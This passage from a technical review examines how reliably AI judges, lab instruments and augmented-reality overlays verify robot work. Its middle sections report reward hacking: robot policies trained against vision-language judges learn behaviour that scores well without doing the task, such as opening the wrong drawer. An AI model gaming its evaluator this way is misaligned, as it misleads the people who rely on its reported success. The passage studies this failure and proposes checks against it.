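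When a robot rarely fails, most of a judge's alarms can be false, as with checker B in the first section. Suppose a judge is right 77% of the time on successes and failures alike, and a robot succeeds in 95% of its runs. In 1,000 runs, the judge correctly flags about 38 of the 50 failures. It also wrongly flags 23% of the 950 successes, or about 218 runs, so only about 15% of its alarms are right.

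Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before the verdict, the odds of failure are 1 to 19. An alarm multiplies them by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, which gives 3.3 to 19.

A pass is more informative. Of the roughly 743 runs that pass, 11 or 12 actually failed, so a pass lowers the chance that a run failed from 5% to about 1.5%.

These figures change if the judge is biased toward either success or failure. The second judge below is invented. It has the same balanced accuracy as the first but is biased toward judging attempts successful, as Gemma was in FailBench. The third has the error rates that *OSCAR* reports.

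| Judge | Right on successes | Right on failures | Alarms per 1,000 runs | Alarms that are right | Passed runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 77% | 77% | 257 | 15% | 1.5% |
| Leans toward success | 90% | 64% | 127 | 25% | 2.1% |
| Leans toward failure | 66% | 90% | 368 | 12% | 0.8% |

The judge that leans toward reporting success wastes less of its supervisors' time on false alarms, but it misses 18 of the 50 failures instead of 11 or 12. For half of all alarms about this robot to be correct, a judge would have to classify 95% of successes and 95% of failures correctly. A later section covers how many alarms people can realistically review.

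### Are cheaper verdicts less credible?

Wan and colleagues argue that no checker is both easy to use and fully trustworthy. They compare four families: people, written rules, trained models such as the judges above, and signals from the robot's own policy. They find that the families that give verdicts more easily, earlier and more often are less credible, meaning that a high score is weaker evidence that the robot did its task.

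The survey supports this as a tendency on physical robots, where human judgment is expensive and written rules need measurements that may not exist. But it does not compare the four families on the same runs, so the ranking depends mostly on reasoning about how each one works. It also notes that studies rarely report the error rate of human labels, so the top family's credibility is largely assumed.

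Some of the survey's examples go against the trend. A simulator's success check is cheap to run, and the collision calculations described earlier come before the robot moves, yet both can be highly credible when their rules and assumptions fit the task. Price is also a poor guide to accuracy among AI judges. RoboJev scored about as well as the much larger commercial models, and it needs about 0.26 seconds of computing per verdict, or roughly $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts. A low price or an early verdict is a reason to ask for evidence about a checker, but it does not show that the checker is bad.

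### When a robot trains against the judge

Developers can use a judge to filter training data or to train a policy directly, and its errors do more harm in the second case. Suppose a judge that is right 77% of the time filters 1,000 recorded runs, half of them successes. It keeps 385 successes and 115 failures, so the share of failures falls from 50% to 23%. Because the robot made these runs before the judge scored them, the scores could not steer it toward runs the judge gets wrong. Scattered mistakes mostly add noise to the data, but a consistent one, such as accepting every run that opens the wrong drawer, would still leave a pattern.

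Reinforcement learning uses the judge's score as a reward. The policy tries many behaviors and repeats those that score well, so if the judge overrates some kind of failure, the policy produces more of it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, with a vision-language model as the only source of reward. The model often reported success too early, such as while the robot was still picking up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

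Schroeder and colleagues had robots learn 40 tasks using only an AI judge's scores. Robots reached a 50% success rate on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, 5 with Gemini 3 Pro, and 24 with the researchers' own judge. In most of the failures with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the robot had found behavior that scored well without doing the task. Failures with the researchers' judge were more often due to scores too flat or noisy to learn from.

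Reward hacking is harder to notice when the robot also gets better at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a judge called Robometer. The success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but the rate of failures from opening the wrong drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. When they used the simulator's exact success signal instead, the success rate rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by less than 2 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

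A simple formula accounts for most of this. If training rewards high scores but penalizes straying from the original policy, the ideal result is

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × e^(score/β),

where β is larger if the penalty is stronger. The prediction below uses β = 0.5 for illustration and treats every run as if it received the average score for its outcome. The score for other failures follows from the published averages.

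| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Failed by opening the wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Robometer scored the correct drawer slightly higher than the wrong one, but the wrong drawer scored far above the average of 0.32. At the start, most failures were runs in which the robot achieved little. Training replaced these with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

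A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, because most failures were obvious. Successes outscored wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time.

The problem also appeared on a physical arm. In 120 trials per method, the untrained policy opened the wrong drawer and failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the exact signal.

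Luo and colleagues suggest a check before training. Developers run the original policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes and look for any kind of failure that scores higher than the runs it could replace. The check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. They also found a fix for training in simulation. Before the judge scores the pictures, developers return every object the instruction does not mention to its starting place, so opening the wrong drawer earns nothing. In 10.8% of trials on the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer and failed.

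Wan and colleagues propose a different safeguard, in which judges not used in training score the robot before and after training. If the robot's score rises sharply with the training judge but not with the others, the gain is probably false. This works only if the judges have different weaknesses. RoboReward-8B gave an average score of 0.95 to both right-drawer and wrong-drawer runs, so it would not have exposed the problem with Robometer. A robot can also learn behavior that misleads the camera itself, which a later section covers.

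### Wrong verdicts while the robot is working

A judge's verdict can also control what a robot does next. In the Google DeepMind study *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model plan simulated tasks and send short commands, such as "put the banana in the bowl", to a policy that moved the arms. A success detector decided when a command was complete and the planner could issue the next one. The researchers then made the detector either report false successes or miss real ones, at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%.

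At an error rate of 10%, neither kind of error did harm. At higher rates, false successes reduced performance drastically, while missed successes had only a moderate effect. This is probably because a false success leads the planner to move on with the banana still on the table, while a missed success only delays the next command until a later check.

The experiment probably understates the harm from missed successes, because the detector's errors were independent from one check to the next. Even a detector that misses a success half the time will miss it at four checks in a row only about 6% of the time. A real judge whose camera has no view into the bowl may give the same wrong answer at every check, and the robot would then keep working on a command it has already completed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their detector also received exact information from the simulator, so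 the 10% result does not show that a judge working only from pictures would be accurate enough.

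## Measuring the product: autonomous laboratories

A video can show a robot putting a crucible of powder into a furnace, but not which compound comes out. Identifying the compound requires measuring the product. The measurement can be independent evidence because it doesn't rely on the robot's cameras, its log or an agent's report. But it needs interpreting, and in an autonomous laboratory AI may do that as well as plan the experiment and direct the robots.

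### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

The targets were compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one. Robots weighed and mixed the starting powders, heated them, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray instrument. Software then identified the compounds in the sample and estimated the amount of each. If the target made up half of the sample or less, the system looked for a better recipe. It tried 355 recipes in total, and according to its own analysis, 130 of them produced their target.

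### How X-rays identify a powder

The atoms in a crystal form regularly spaced layers. X-rays scattered by successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law:

λ = 2*d* sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The instrument scans a range of angles and records a peak wherever some spacing in the crystal satisfies this equation. A powder contains grains in every orientation, so a single scan covers all the spacings. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacings, and their heights depend largely on which atoms sit where.

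Many samples are mixtures with overlapping patterns. To separate them, chemists use Rietveld refinement. They propose a list of compounds, calculate the pattern that the mixture would produce, and adjust the amounts, spacings and other details until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

*R* = √[Σ *w*(*y*_measured − *y*_calculated)² / Σ *w* *y*_measured²],

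where *y* is the X-ray intensity at each angle and *w* gives more weight to the more precise readings.

In the A-Lab, a neural network proposed the compounds and a second program refined the fit. According to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues, the second program was trained with rewards for reducing the misfit. Its training data were eight patterns, all from samples of the same compound.

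This procedure can favor the expected compound in two ways. The fit can include only compounds on the list, and the target is always a candidate. A good fit also shows only that the proposed compound could have produced the pattern, and another compound might fit equally well. In terms of odds,

odds of new over known, after the scan = odds before × P(pattern if new) / P(pattern if known).

If the two compounds would produce almost the same pattern, the last fraction is close to 1, and even a perfect fit barely changes the odds.

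### The critique

In March 2024, chemists from Princeton University and University College London published a detailed critique. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the 41 compounds and two more that people had made by reworking failed attempts. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of these 43 samples as mostly target. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36:

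| Error | Samples affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is very poor and often misses strong peaks | 18 | In the sample meant to be Ba₂ZrSnO₆, a mixture of starting materials and known compounds explains the pattern better |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, described below |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, described below |
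| The identification is right, but the compound is already known | 3 | Other chemists reported MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ in 1993 |

The counts add up to more than 36 because some samples have several errors.

The third error is the most common. Two metals in a crystal can each have their own positions (an ordered structure) or share the same positions at random (a disordered one). The database that supplied the targets contains only ordered structures, because disordered ones are hard to calculate. Many of its "new" compounds were therefore ordered versions of known disordered materials.

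Sometimes diffraction can distinguish the two. The predicted, ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄ would have a peak at about 21.1° on the instrument's scale, and the measured pattern has none. The other peaks correspond to a repeating unit 4.2031 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). That unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide, so a random mixture with one quarter nickel should have a width of

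4.214 − 0.25 × (4.214 − 4.1718) = 4.2035 ångströms.

The sample almost certainly had the right elements in the right proportions. But it was a mixture that chemists had studied for decades.

In other cases, diffraction is little help. Tin and antimony, neighbors in the periodic table, scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered forms of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the sample as a mixture of tin oxide and a known compound related to the pigment Naples Yellow.

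They concluded that none of the A-Lab's materials were new when the paper appeared, including CaFe₂P₂O₉, the one compound in which they found none of the four errors. The A-Lab's supplement cites a 2023 article, published after the team had submitted its paper, that describes this compound as a natural mineral.

The critique had to rely on X-ray data reconstructed from published graphs, and it doesn't present its fits as definitive. For several compounds, it shows that the evidence cannot distinguish the target from a known material, which undermines a claim of discovery but doesn't prove that the target was absent.

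### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reported that he presented further data to support the results. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues then published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in which they reanalyzed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. They judged the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. They also removed one target that they had mistakenly included in the software's training data, leaving 57 targets. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The critique's 36 samples are a different set, which includes the two that people had reworked and excludes those in which the target made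 up less than half of the sample.

The correction also states that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which stated that 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports as far as its authors knew. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, drops this sentence and removes "novel" from the title. It acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

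The critique and the correction conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions:

| Question | Main evidence | Answer for the A-Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robots run? | Task records | Mostly. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, the average rate of operational faults was about 3.9%, and broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of samples |
| Did the target form? | X-ray diffraction | In 36 of 57 cases, with four unclear |
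| Was it new? | Databases, the literature and proof of a difference from known compounds | No, according to Leeman and colleagues; the A-Lab team now claims only that the targets were new to its platform |

The second answer depends on how "made" is defined. The corrected article counts a target as made if the sample contains either the ordered version or a partly disordered one. The A-Lab team can therefore count a disordered product as a success even if critics consider it a known material. The sample also need not be pure, and many of the 36 samples contain prominent by-products.

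The reanalysis is independent of the A-Lab's software but not of its measurements, since the same team used the same X-ray scans. Independent evidence could come from a test of which elements are present, or from neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some metals that look alike in X-ray scans. Leeman and colleagues also recommend testing known compounds before concluding that a new one has formed. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that a knowledgeable person would have to interpret the data until AI can handle atoms sharing positions.

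### Errors that a pipetting robot does not record

Many autonomous laboratories work with liquids, and a robot's log can show a flawless series of transfers even when a pipette tip was missing. Expensive liquid handlers monitor the pressure in each pipette to detect such faults. The Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot common in university laboratories, has no pressure sensors. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for two kinds of error on this robot.

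The first kind is in the protocol, the program that lists the robot's steps. In a test that copies DNA, one well, the control, should contain no DNA, so that any signal from it reveals contamination. If the program uses the same tip for a DNA sample and then for the control, the robot will contaminate the control without reporting an error. AEGIS gives a language model the program and a list of 22 rules, such as "use a fresh tip between every DNA sample and the control", and has the model identify any rules the program breaks.

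The test used 24 protocols, 13 of them with a planted error. Two of the 11 supposedly correct ones, taken from published examples, turned out to reuse tips as well, so 15 protocols were faulty and 9 were correct. Given the list of rules, all five language models found every faulty protocol. The best three wrongly rejected one correct protocol each, for a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Without the list, three of the five models rejected eight of the nine correct protocols. A simple pattern-matching program that used the rules without a language model missed five of the faulty protocols.

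These results are good, but every planted error broke a rule on the list, so they don't show how well AEGIS finds errors that no rule covers.

The second kind of error is physical: a missing tip, an air bubble, or liquid that never enters or never leaves the tip. A webcam in front of the robot supplies four pictures for each well, and the check works as follows:

1. Software cuts out the tip from each picture and combines the four cut-outs into a list of 9,216 brightness values, *x*.
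2. A statistical model, built only from normal transfers, compresses the list to 15 numbers and then reconstructs it as *x̂*.
3. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the two, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². A transfer unlike the normal ones reconstructs badly and gets a high score.

Setty and colleagues tested this on recordings, each time leaving one plate of wells out of the training data. The system caught 23 of 36 planted failures. It caught all 3 failures where most of the liquid stayed in the tip and 5 of 6 where none came out, but only 1 of 6 with air bubbles. It also raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells, so its balanced accuracy was only 0.52, about the same as guessing.

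The paper's main result for this test is an F₁ score of 0.71, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. A system that flagged every well would have scored 0.88, because 36 of the 46 wells were failures. The camera does pick up something useful, since a randomly chosen failure had a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal well about 80% of the time. The weak point was the alarm threshold, although ten normal wells are too few to be sure.

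In live use, the anomaly score cannot stop the robot. It only selects wells for a vision-language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which decides whether to pause the run. In a second mode, the model examines every well after the first six, which the system uses for calibration. The researchers planted one failure per run and made five runs for each condition:

| Planted failure | Caught when the score selects wells | Caught when the model examines every well |
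|---|---|---|
| No tip | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |
| Part of the liquid left in the tip, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Water is nearly invisible in a transparent tip, which is a serious limit because many laboratory liquids are just as clear. The model also struggled when the tip had never filled, because the tip is empty after a normal transfer too.

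On average, the robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failed transfer. If a protocol uses one tip for several wells, the stop may come too late to protect the next well. Setty and colleagues suggest adding a camera above the plate to measure how much liquid each well received, which would check the product instead of the pipette.

### Modeled volumes and measured ones

Two systems published in October 2026 are meant to keep fuller records of laboratory work. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a digital twin of a laboratory at Google. The twin keeps a running account of the liquid in every well. When the robot transfers 100 microliters, for example, the twin subtracts that amount from one well and adds it to another.

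Before the robot acts, VERID simulates the commands on a copy of its digital twin. It rejected an agent's plan to lower eight pipette tips into a trough because the tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. After the robot acts, VERID stores the commands, snapshots of the twin, video and instrument readings, all timestamped by a common clock. The snapshots contain modeled volumes, while the instrument readings include absorbance, a measure of how much light a well blocks.

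In a test with food dyes, an agent running on a preview version of Gemini 4 Argon instructed the robot to dilute each dye by half 11 times in a row. The plate reader showed that each step had diluted most of the dyes by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.45, the dye in the last well would be about 60 times weaker than in the first, instead of 2,048 times. The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator found from side-view video that dense dye was settling at the bottom of the wells, where the pipette tips drew it up again, and that some tips were pressing against the bottom. After the agent changed the pipetting heights and the mixing, each step diluted the dye by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99.

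In another test, seven of eight pipettes each added 4.9 microliters too much to a 12-microliter dose, because they had been used to stir the dye beforehand and some of it clung to the inside of their tips. At first, the eighth pipette, which was dry, seemed to deliver about 28% too little. The agent noticed that only the other seven had been used for stirring, so it repeated the test with a different pipette left dry, and the apparent shortfall moved to that pipette. The twin could not represent the film of dye inside the tips, so its volumes were wrong for seven of the eight wells.

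*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record format called SDL-Traj, which distinguishes three replies from an instrument. "Accepted" means that the command has joined the instrument's queue, "completed" that a stated condition for completion has been met, and "failed" that the instrument cannot finish. Treating "accepted" as "completed" would repeat the mistake with the indicator light at Three Mile Island. Each measurement must also include its unit, time and calibration version, and be flagged if it is missing or out of date.

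| | VERID | SDL-Traj |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Recorded line by line, with links to video | Recorded with the events that led to them and the instrument's reply |
| Volume in each well | Modeled | No required field; a measured value could be stored if an instrument supplies one |
| Product | Absorbance, measured by a plate reader | Any instrument reading; a proposed benchmark compares the delivered mass with the target |
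| Testing so far | Three case studies with dyes and water on one robotic set-up | None; the control software and a basic log exist, but the format is only a proposal |

Neither paper gives an error rate for its records. VERID has not been tested with biological or hazardous materials, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their existing log is not tamper-evident.

Even a measured product may leave a modeled volume unchecked. Absorbance follows the Beer–Lambert law, *A* = ε*cl*, where ε depends on the dye, *c* is its concentration and *l* is the depth of liquid that the light crosses. In a straight-sided well of area *S*, with an amount *n* of dye in a volume *V*, the concentration is *n*/*V* and the depth is *V*/*S*. For light passing straight down through the well,

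*A* = ε × (*n*/*V*) × (*V*/*S*) = ε*n*/*S*.

The volume of liquid cancels out of the plate reader's measurement, so if a robot added the right amount of dye but too little water, the reading would be the same and the digital twin would still list the intended volume. Weighing the plate before and after dispensing would reveal the missing water.

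## Augmented-reality overlays

An augmented-reality overlay is an image that a headset, tablet or phone adds to the user's view of a real place, so that it seems to be part of the scene. A person can check where a machine put something by looking at the result with the design drawn over it. This is useful for work that can't be put into an instrument the way a laboratory's product can, such as a wall or a row of drilled holes. If the device drew the outline of a computer mouse on the stand, a supervisor would notice immediately that the real mouse was still in the gripper.

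### How an overlay works

Making and using an overlay takes four steps.

1. The device locates the viewer. It estimates its own position and the direction it faces by tracking visible features of the room with its cameras and combining them with readings from its motion sensors.
2. Software registers the reference model, which means aligning it with the physical scene. Often someone fixes a printed marker or QR code at a known point in the model. When the camera detects the marker, the software calculates how to shift and turn the model so that the real marker and its counterpart in the model coincide.
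3. The device draws the model as it would look from the viewer's position. A point that is a distance *X* to the side and *Z* ahead appears *x* = *fX*/*Z* pixels from the center of the picture, where *f* depends on the lens.
4. A person or a program looks for differences between the drawing and the scene.

Tao, Li and Bosché (2025), in *Autonomous Mixed Reality Framework for Real-Time Construction Inspection*, automated the fourth step on the HoloLens 2, a Microsoft headset with a transparent display. An AI model finds electrical sockets and switches in the camera picture. The headset's depth sensor measures the distance to each one, and the software reverses the drawing calculation to locate it in the room. The software averages the object's distance from its planned position over 30 frames. The user sees a green box around the object if the average is within a set limit and a red one otherwise.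 A yellow box marks an object that is missing from the building model.

### Results, paths, beliefs and plans

Comparing an overlay of the intended result with the real scene gives evidence about the physical outcome, as long as the design is right and the overlay is accurately aligned with the scene.

An overlay of the recorded path shows where the machine has been, for example by drawing a line in the air where the robot's hand moved. The overlay can be no more accurate than the log, so the software should draw it from measured positions rather than commands. A low sampling rate can also distort it. If the hand swings through a half circle with a radius of 30 cm between two log records, a straight line between the recorded points will be up to 30 cm from the real path. The drawn line could then pass through an obstacle the robot avoided, or miss one it hit.

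Other overlays show what the robot believes or plans, which can help explain a mistake but is not evidence of what the robot did. If the robot's software had drawn a box labeled "mouse" around the empty stand, an engineer would understand why the agent reported success. Ikeda and Szafir, in *Advancing the Design of Visual Debugging Tools for Roboticists*, compare an augmented-reality display of a robot's sensor data and internal state with two kinds of screen display.

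An overlay can also show what a robot was able to see. People tend to assume that a robot sees whatever they see, and may ask it to handle objects outside its view. Wang, Phatak and Ocampo (2025) designed four augmented-reality indicators of a robot's field of view to correct this assumption. An investigator could use a similar overlay to judge whether an event is missing from a log because it never happened or because the camera was facing away.

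### The geometry of misalignment

A small error in angle becomes a large error at a distance. If the overlay is off by an angle *a*, a point at distance *d* shifts by

shift = *d* tan(*a*).

An angular error of 0.5° shifts the overlay by 5.2 cm at a distance of 6 m (6 × 0.00873 = 0.052 m), but by only 0.9 cm at 1 m. Keeping the shift below 5 mm at 6 m would require an angle accurate to about 0.05°.

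*d* is the distance from the viewer if the device has misjudged the direction it faces, and the distance from the marker if it has misjudged the marker's angle. Suppose a marker is 10 cm wide and the software places one edge 1 mm too far away. The angle is then wrong by 0.57°, and the overlay is 6 cm out of place at a distance of 6 m from the marker. If the software uses two markers 2 m apart, the same 1 mm error shifts the overlay by only 3 mm. Several widely spaced markers therefore position the overlay more accurately than one.

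An overlay that is correctly aligned at first can drift as the viewer walks away from the marker. The device then estimates its position from its own tracking, and small errors accumulate until it detects a marker again.

Depth errors are harder to notice. A point twice as far away and twice as far to the side appears at the same pixel, so an overlay can look right from one position even if it is at the wrong depth. Suppose a headset draws a mark 2.0 m away that should be on a wall 2.2 m away. The mark looks correct from directly in front, but if the viewer steps 0.5 m to the side, it seems to slide along the wall by

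0.5 × (2.2 − 2.0) / 2.0 = 0.05 m.

This effect is called parallax. The mark would slide the same way if the headset had placed it correctly and the builders had put the wall 20 cm too far back, so the viewer cannot tell from the sliding alone whether the overlay or the wall is out of place.

Errors in occlusion, in which a nearer object hides a farther one, cause similar confusion. A virtual pipe that belongs behind a real duct should disappear where the duct covers it. If the device doesn't detect the duct, it draws the whole pipe, which seems to be in front.

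### What inspectors find with a headset

Most tests of overlays for finding errors come from construction, where the reference is usually a building information model, a detailed three-dimensional description of the building. In *Augmented Reality to Enable Users to Identify Deviations for Model Reconciliation*, Chalhoub, Ayer and McCord (2021) tested how well people could spot differences between such a model and a real hallway with exposed pipes, ducts and cables. A contractor laser-scanned the hallway to an accuracy of about 3 mm and made a matching model. The researchers then introduced four differences into the model.

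The participants were 27 graduate students in construction management, most of whom had worked in the industry. They wore a first-generation HoloLens and named every difference they noticed, without knowing how many there were. Most finished in two to three minutes.

| Difference between model and hallway | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| Ventilation box shifted by 46 cm (18 inches) | 96% |
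| Electrical conduit shifted by 30 cm (12 inches) | 96% |
| Conduit in the model but missing from the hallway | 74% |
| Conduit shifted by 5 cm (2 inches) | 41% |

About 40% of the participants (11 of 27) also reported at least one difference that did not exist. They made 13 false reports in total, all about shifts of less than 5 cm. Eleven people correctly reported the real 5 cm shift, so more than half of the reports of small differences (13 of 24) were false. An angular error of 0.5° causes a shift of about 5 cm at 6 m, so a real shift of that size is easy to confuse with misalignment. Chalhoub and colleagues blame parallax and imperfect tracking for many of the errors. Some participants mistook these effects for real differences, while others dismissed the real 5 cm shift as an effect of the headset.

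Some participants may have overlooked the missing conduit because the headset draws one exactly where the real one should be, and they assumed the real one was hidden behind the drawing. This result is more surprising, since an overlay might seem ideal for finding something that isn't there. The researchers suggest dimming the model or switching it on and off. Participants could already do this by saying "model", but they had to think of it.

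The study classes any shift above 5 cm as large, but it tested only two large shifts, of 30 cm and 46 cm, so it provides no evidence on how many people would notice a shift of 10 or 20 cm.

*Applying Augmented Reality to Construction Quality Inspections* (Kim and Olsen, 2021) compares inspection using an augmented-reality headset with ordinary inspection using paper plans. In a test at Auburn University in Alabama, students inspected a room for embeds, the metal fittings in a concrete wall to which builders later attach steel or wood. The 21 students with a HoloLens headset scored an average of 90.2 points out of 100, and the 25 with paper plans scored 86.4. If the methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Kim and Olsen call the result weak. The headset group did better at recognizing two embeds that were turned on edge, but the overlay sometimes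 drifted and had to be realigned.

Other researchers have used overlays to inspect rebar, the steel bars inside concrete. Chalhoub and colleagues describe a handheld system that checks for missing bars before workers pour the concrete, and a study of how mobile augmented reality affects inspectors' spatial awareness and mental effort. They give no tolerance for either, and note that such studies look at one specialized element instead of a whole building system.

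### How accurately devices place an overlay

A person can find small errors only if the device puts the overlay in the right place. Kim and Olsen (2025), in *Enhancing Construction Inspection with Augmented Reality*, asked 32 students to place a surveying target where they saw each of three virtual pipes on an outdoor site. A surveying instrument measured how far the target was from the correct position. The average error was 8.3 cm with a HoloLens 2, 8.9 cm with a handheld GPS device, 9.1 cm with an iPad and 15.9 cm with an iPhone. Many construction tasks require an accuracy of 3 to 6 mm. The measured errors include the students' mistakes in placing the target, and the devices worked without markers. Kim and Olsen cite earlier tests with markers, or with stationary viewers and controlled lighting, in which errors were slightly above 1 mm.

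Automated comparison has the same problem because it depends on the same tracking. Tao and colleagues tested their system in rooms where the sockets and switches were already in the positions given by the model, so any difference it measured was an error. In an office with 20 sockets and switches, the average error was 16 cm when the inspector rolled around on a chair to keep the headset level with the sockets, and about 52 cm when the inspector stood and walked normally. In an earlier test in a living room, the system showed a green box, indicating approval, for differences of up to 1 m, so it could have approved a socket 90 cm from its planned position.

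Programs do better when they only have to check whether an object is present. *Real Time Volume to Plane Comparison for Mixed-Reality based Progress Monitoring* describes a HoloLens system that checks for beams, columns and walls. At its best settings, its accuracy was 95.2%, its precision (the share of "present" verdicts that were right) was 96.5%, and its recall (the share of existing objects that it found) was 97.3%. These figures imply that about 77% of the objects existed and that the system's balanced accuracy was about 0.93. They also imply that it reported about 12% of the missing objects as present, which matters more than the overall accuracy to an inspector looking for missing parts.

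Software can reduce drift by using the building itself as a marker. *BIM-Constrained Optimization for Accurate Localization and Deviation Correction in Construction Monitoring* (Bikandi, Shaheer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that matches the walls a camera detects to walls in the model, then keeps adjusting the model's position to minimize the differences. In two offices and two construction sites, the method reduced the average angle between matched walls by 52% and the distance between them by 61%, compared with aligning the model by hand once at the start.

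However, these are the same differences that the software is designed to minimize. The researchers had no independent measurement of the camera's path, so they could not calculate the true error. They also assume that the builders put every wall exactly where the model has it. If a wall is out of place, the software may treat the discrepancy as drift and move the overlay to match the wall, which would hide the mistake.

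The most accurate of these systems works at close range. In *BIM-Based Mixed-Reality Application for Geometric Inspection of Prefabricated Bridge Decks*, Nguyen and Shim (2026) used a HoloLens 2 to inspect concrete bridge sections in a factory, where the tolerance is 5 mm. They aligned the model using three 10 cm-wide markers. At the best camera setting, the largest error in locating a marker was 2.1 mm from 70 cm away but 6.4 mm from 90 cm. They therefore recommend staying within 70 cm of a marker when measuring to decide whether a part is acceptable. Drift reached 8.2 mm after the user walked 12 m, which is more than the tolerance, so they also recommend fixing the overlay to a reference point close to the part.

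Nguyen and Shim tested the system on a small model of a bridge section with openings they had deliberately shifted by 2 to 10 mm. The system measured the shifts to within 2 mm, which is accurate enough to check a 5 mm tolerance but not to measure the smallest shifts reliably. They then used it on full-size sections and found misplaced openings there too. They did not count how many errors inspectors found or missed, so the study is much weaker evidence of how well people inspect with the system than of how accurately it measures.

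### What tolerance the evidence supports

A safe tolerance has to be larger than the average error. Tao and colleagues conclude that their system can confirm positions only to within 16 cm, and only under strict conditions. But if 16 cm is the average error for a correctly placed socket, a 16 cm limit would reject roughly half of the correct ones. All the errors in the seated test were below 30 cm, so a 30 cm limit would have accepted every socket. For the standing test and the test of four devices, the table uses the average error plus two standard deviations, which should cover most readings.

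| Study | Tolerance it supports |
|---|---|
| Chalhoub and colleagues | 30 cm; most people missed a 5 cm shift |
| Kim and Olsen, headset and paper plans | Unknown, because the scores do not separate errors by size |
| Kim and Olsen, four devices | About 15 cm with the HoloLens 2 and 30 cm with the iPhone |
| Tao and colleagues | About 30 cm seated and 1 m standing |
| *Real Time Volume to Plane Comparison for Mixed-Reality based Progress Monitoring* | Presence or absence only |
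| Bikandi and colleagues | Unknown, because the true error is unknown |
| Nguyen and Shim | 5 mm, within 70 cm of a marker and in steady indoor light |

Tao and colleagues used the same model of headset as Nguyen and Shim, yet the two studies' tolerances differ by a factor of at least 60. In the office, the user walked up to 15 m from a single QR code, and the system also had to detect each socket and measure its depth. In the factory, the markers were close to the parts. The number of markers and the distance from them can evidently matter more than the choice of headset.

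### Applying this to work done by robots

People did the building work in these studies, but a bracket 30 cm out of place would be just as visible if a robot had mounted it. Robot arms tend to work within about a meter of a fixed base, where an angular error of 0.5° shifts the overlay by less than 1 cm. With markers on the workbench, conditions would be closer to those in the bridge factory than in the hallway, and a tolerance of 3 cm, like the one for the mouse on the stand, seems achievable. This is an inference from the geometry, and none of these studies tested it.

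The evidence applies less well to robots' work for two other reasons. An overlay shows position and shape, so it can't reveal whether a robot has tightened a screw or fully inserted a plug. The students in the hallway had four real differences to find. If they inspected the work of a robot that rarely makes mistakes, most of their reports could be false, like the AI judges' alarms.

Robots can also share errors with the overlay. Suppose a drilling robot and an inspector's headset both use the same marker to find their position, and someone has attached it 4 cm too far to the left. The robot will drill every hole 4 cm too far to the left, and the headset will shift the overlay by the same amount, so the holes will match the overlay. To provide an independent check, the headset needs a marker whose position someone has measured separately.

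### Studies with robots

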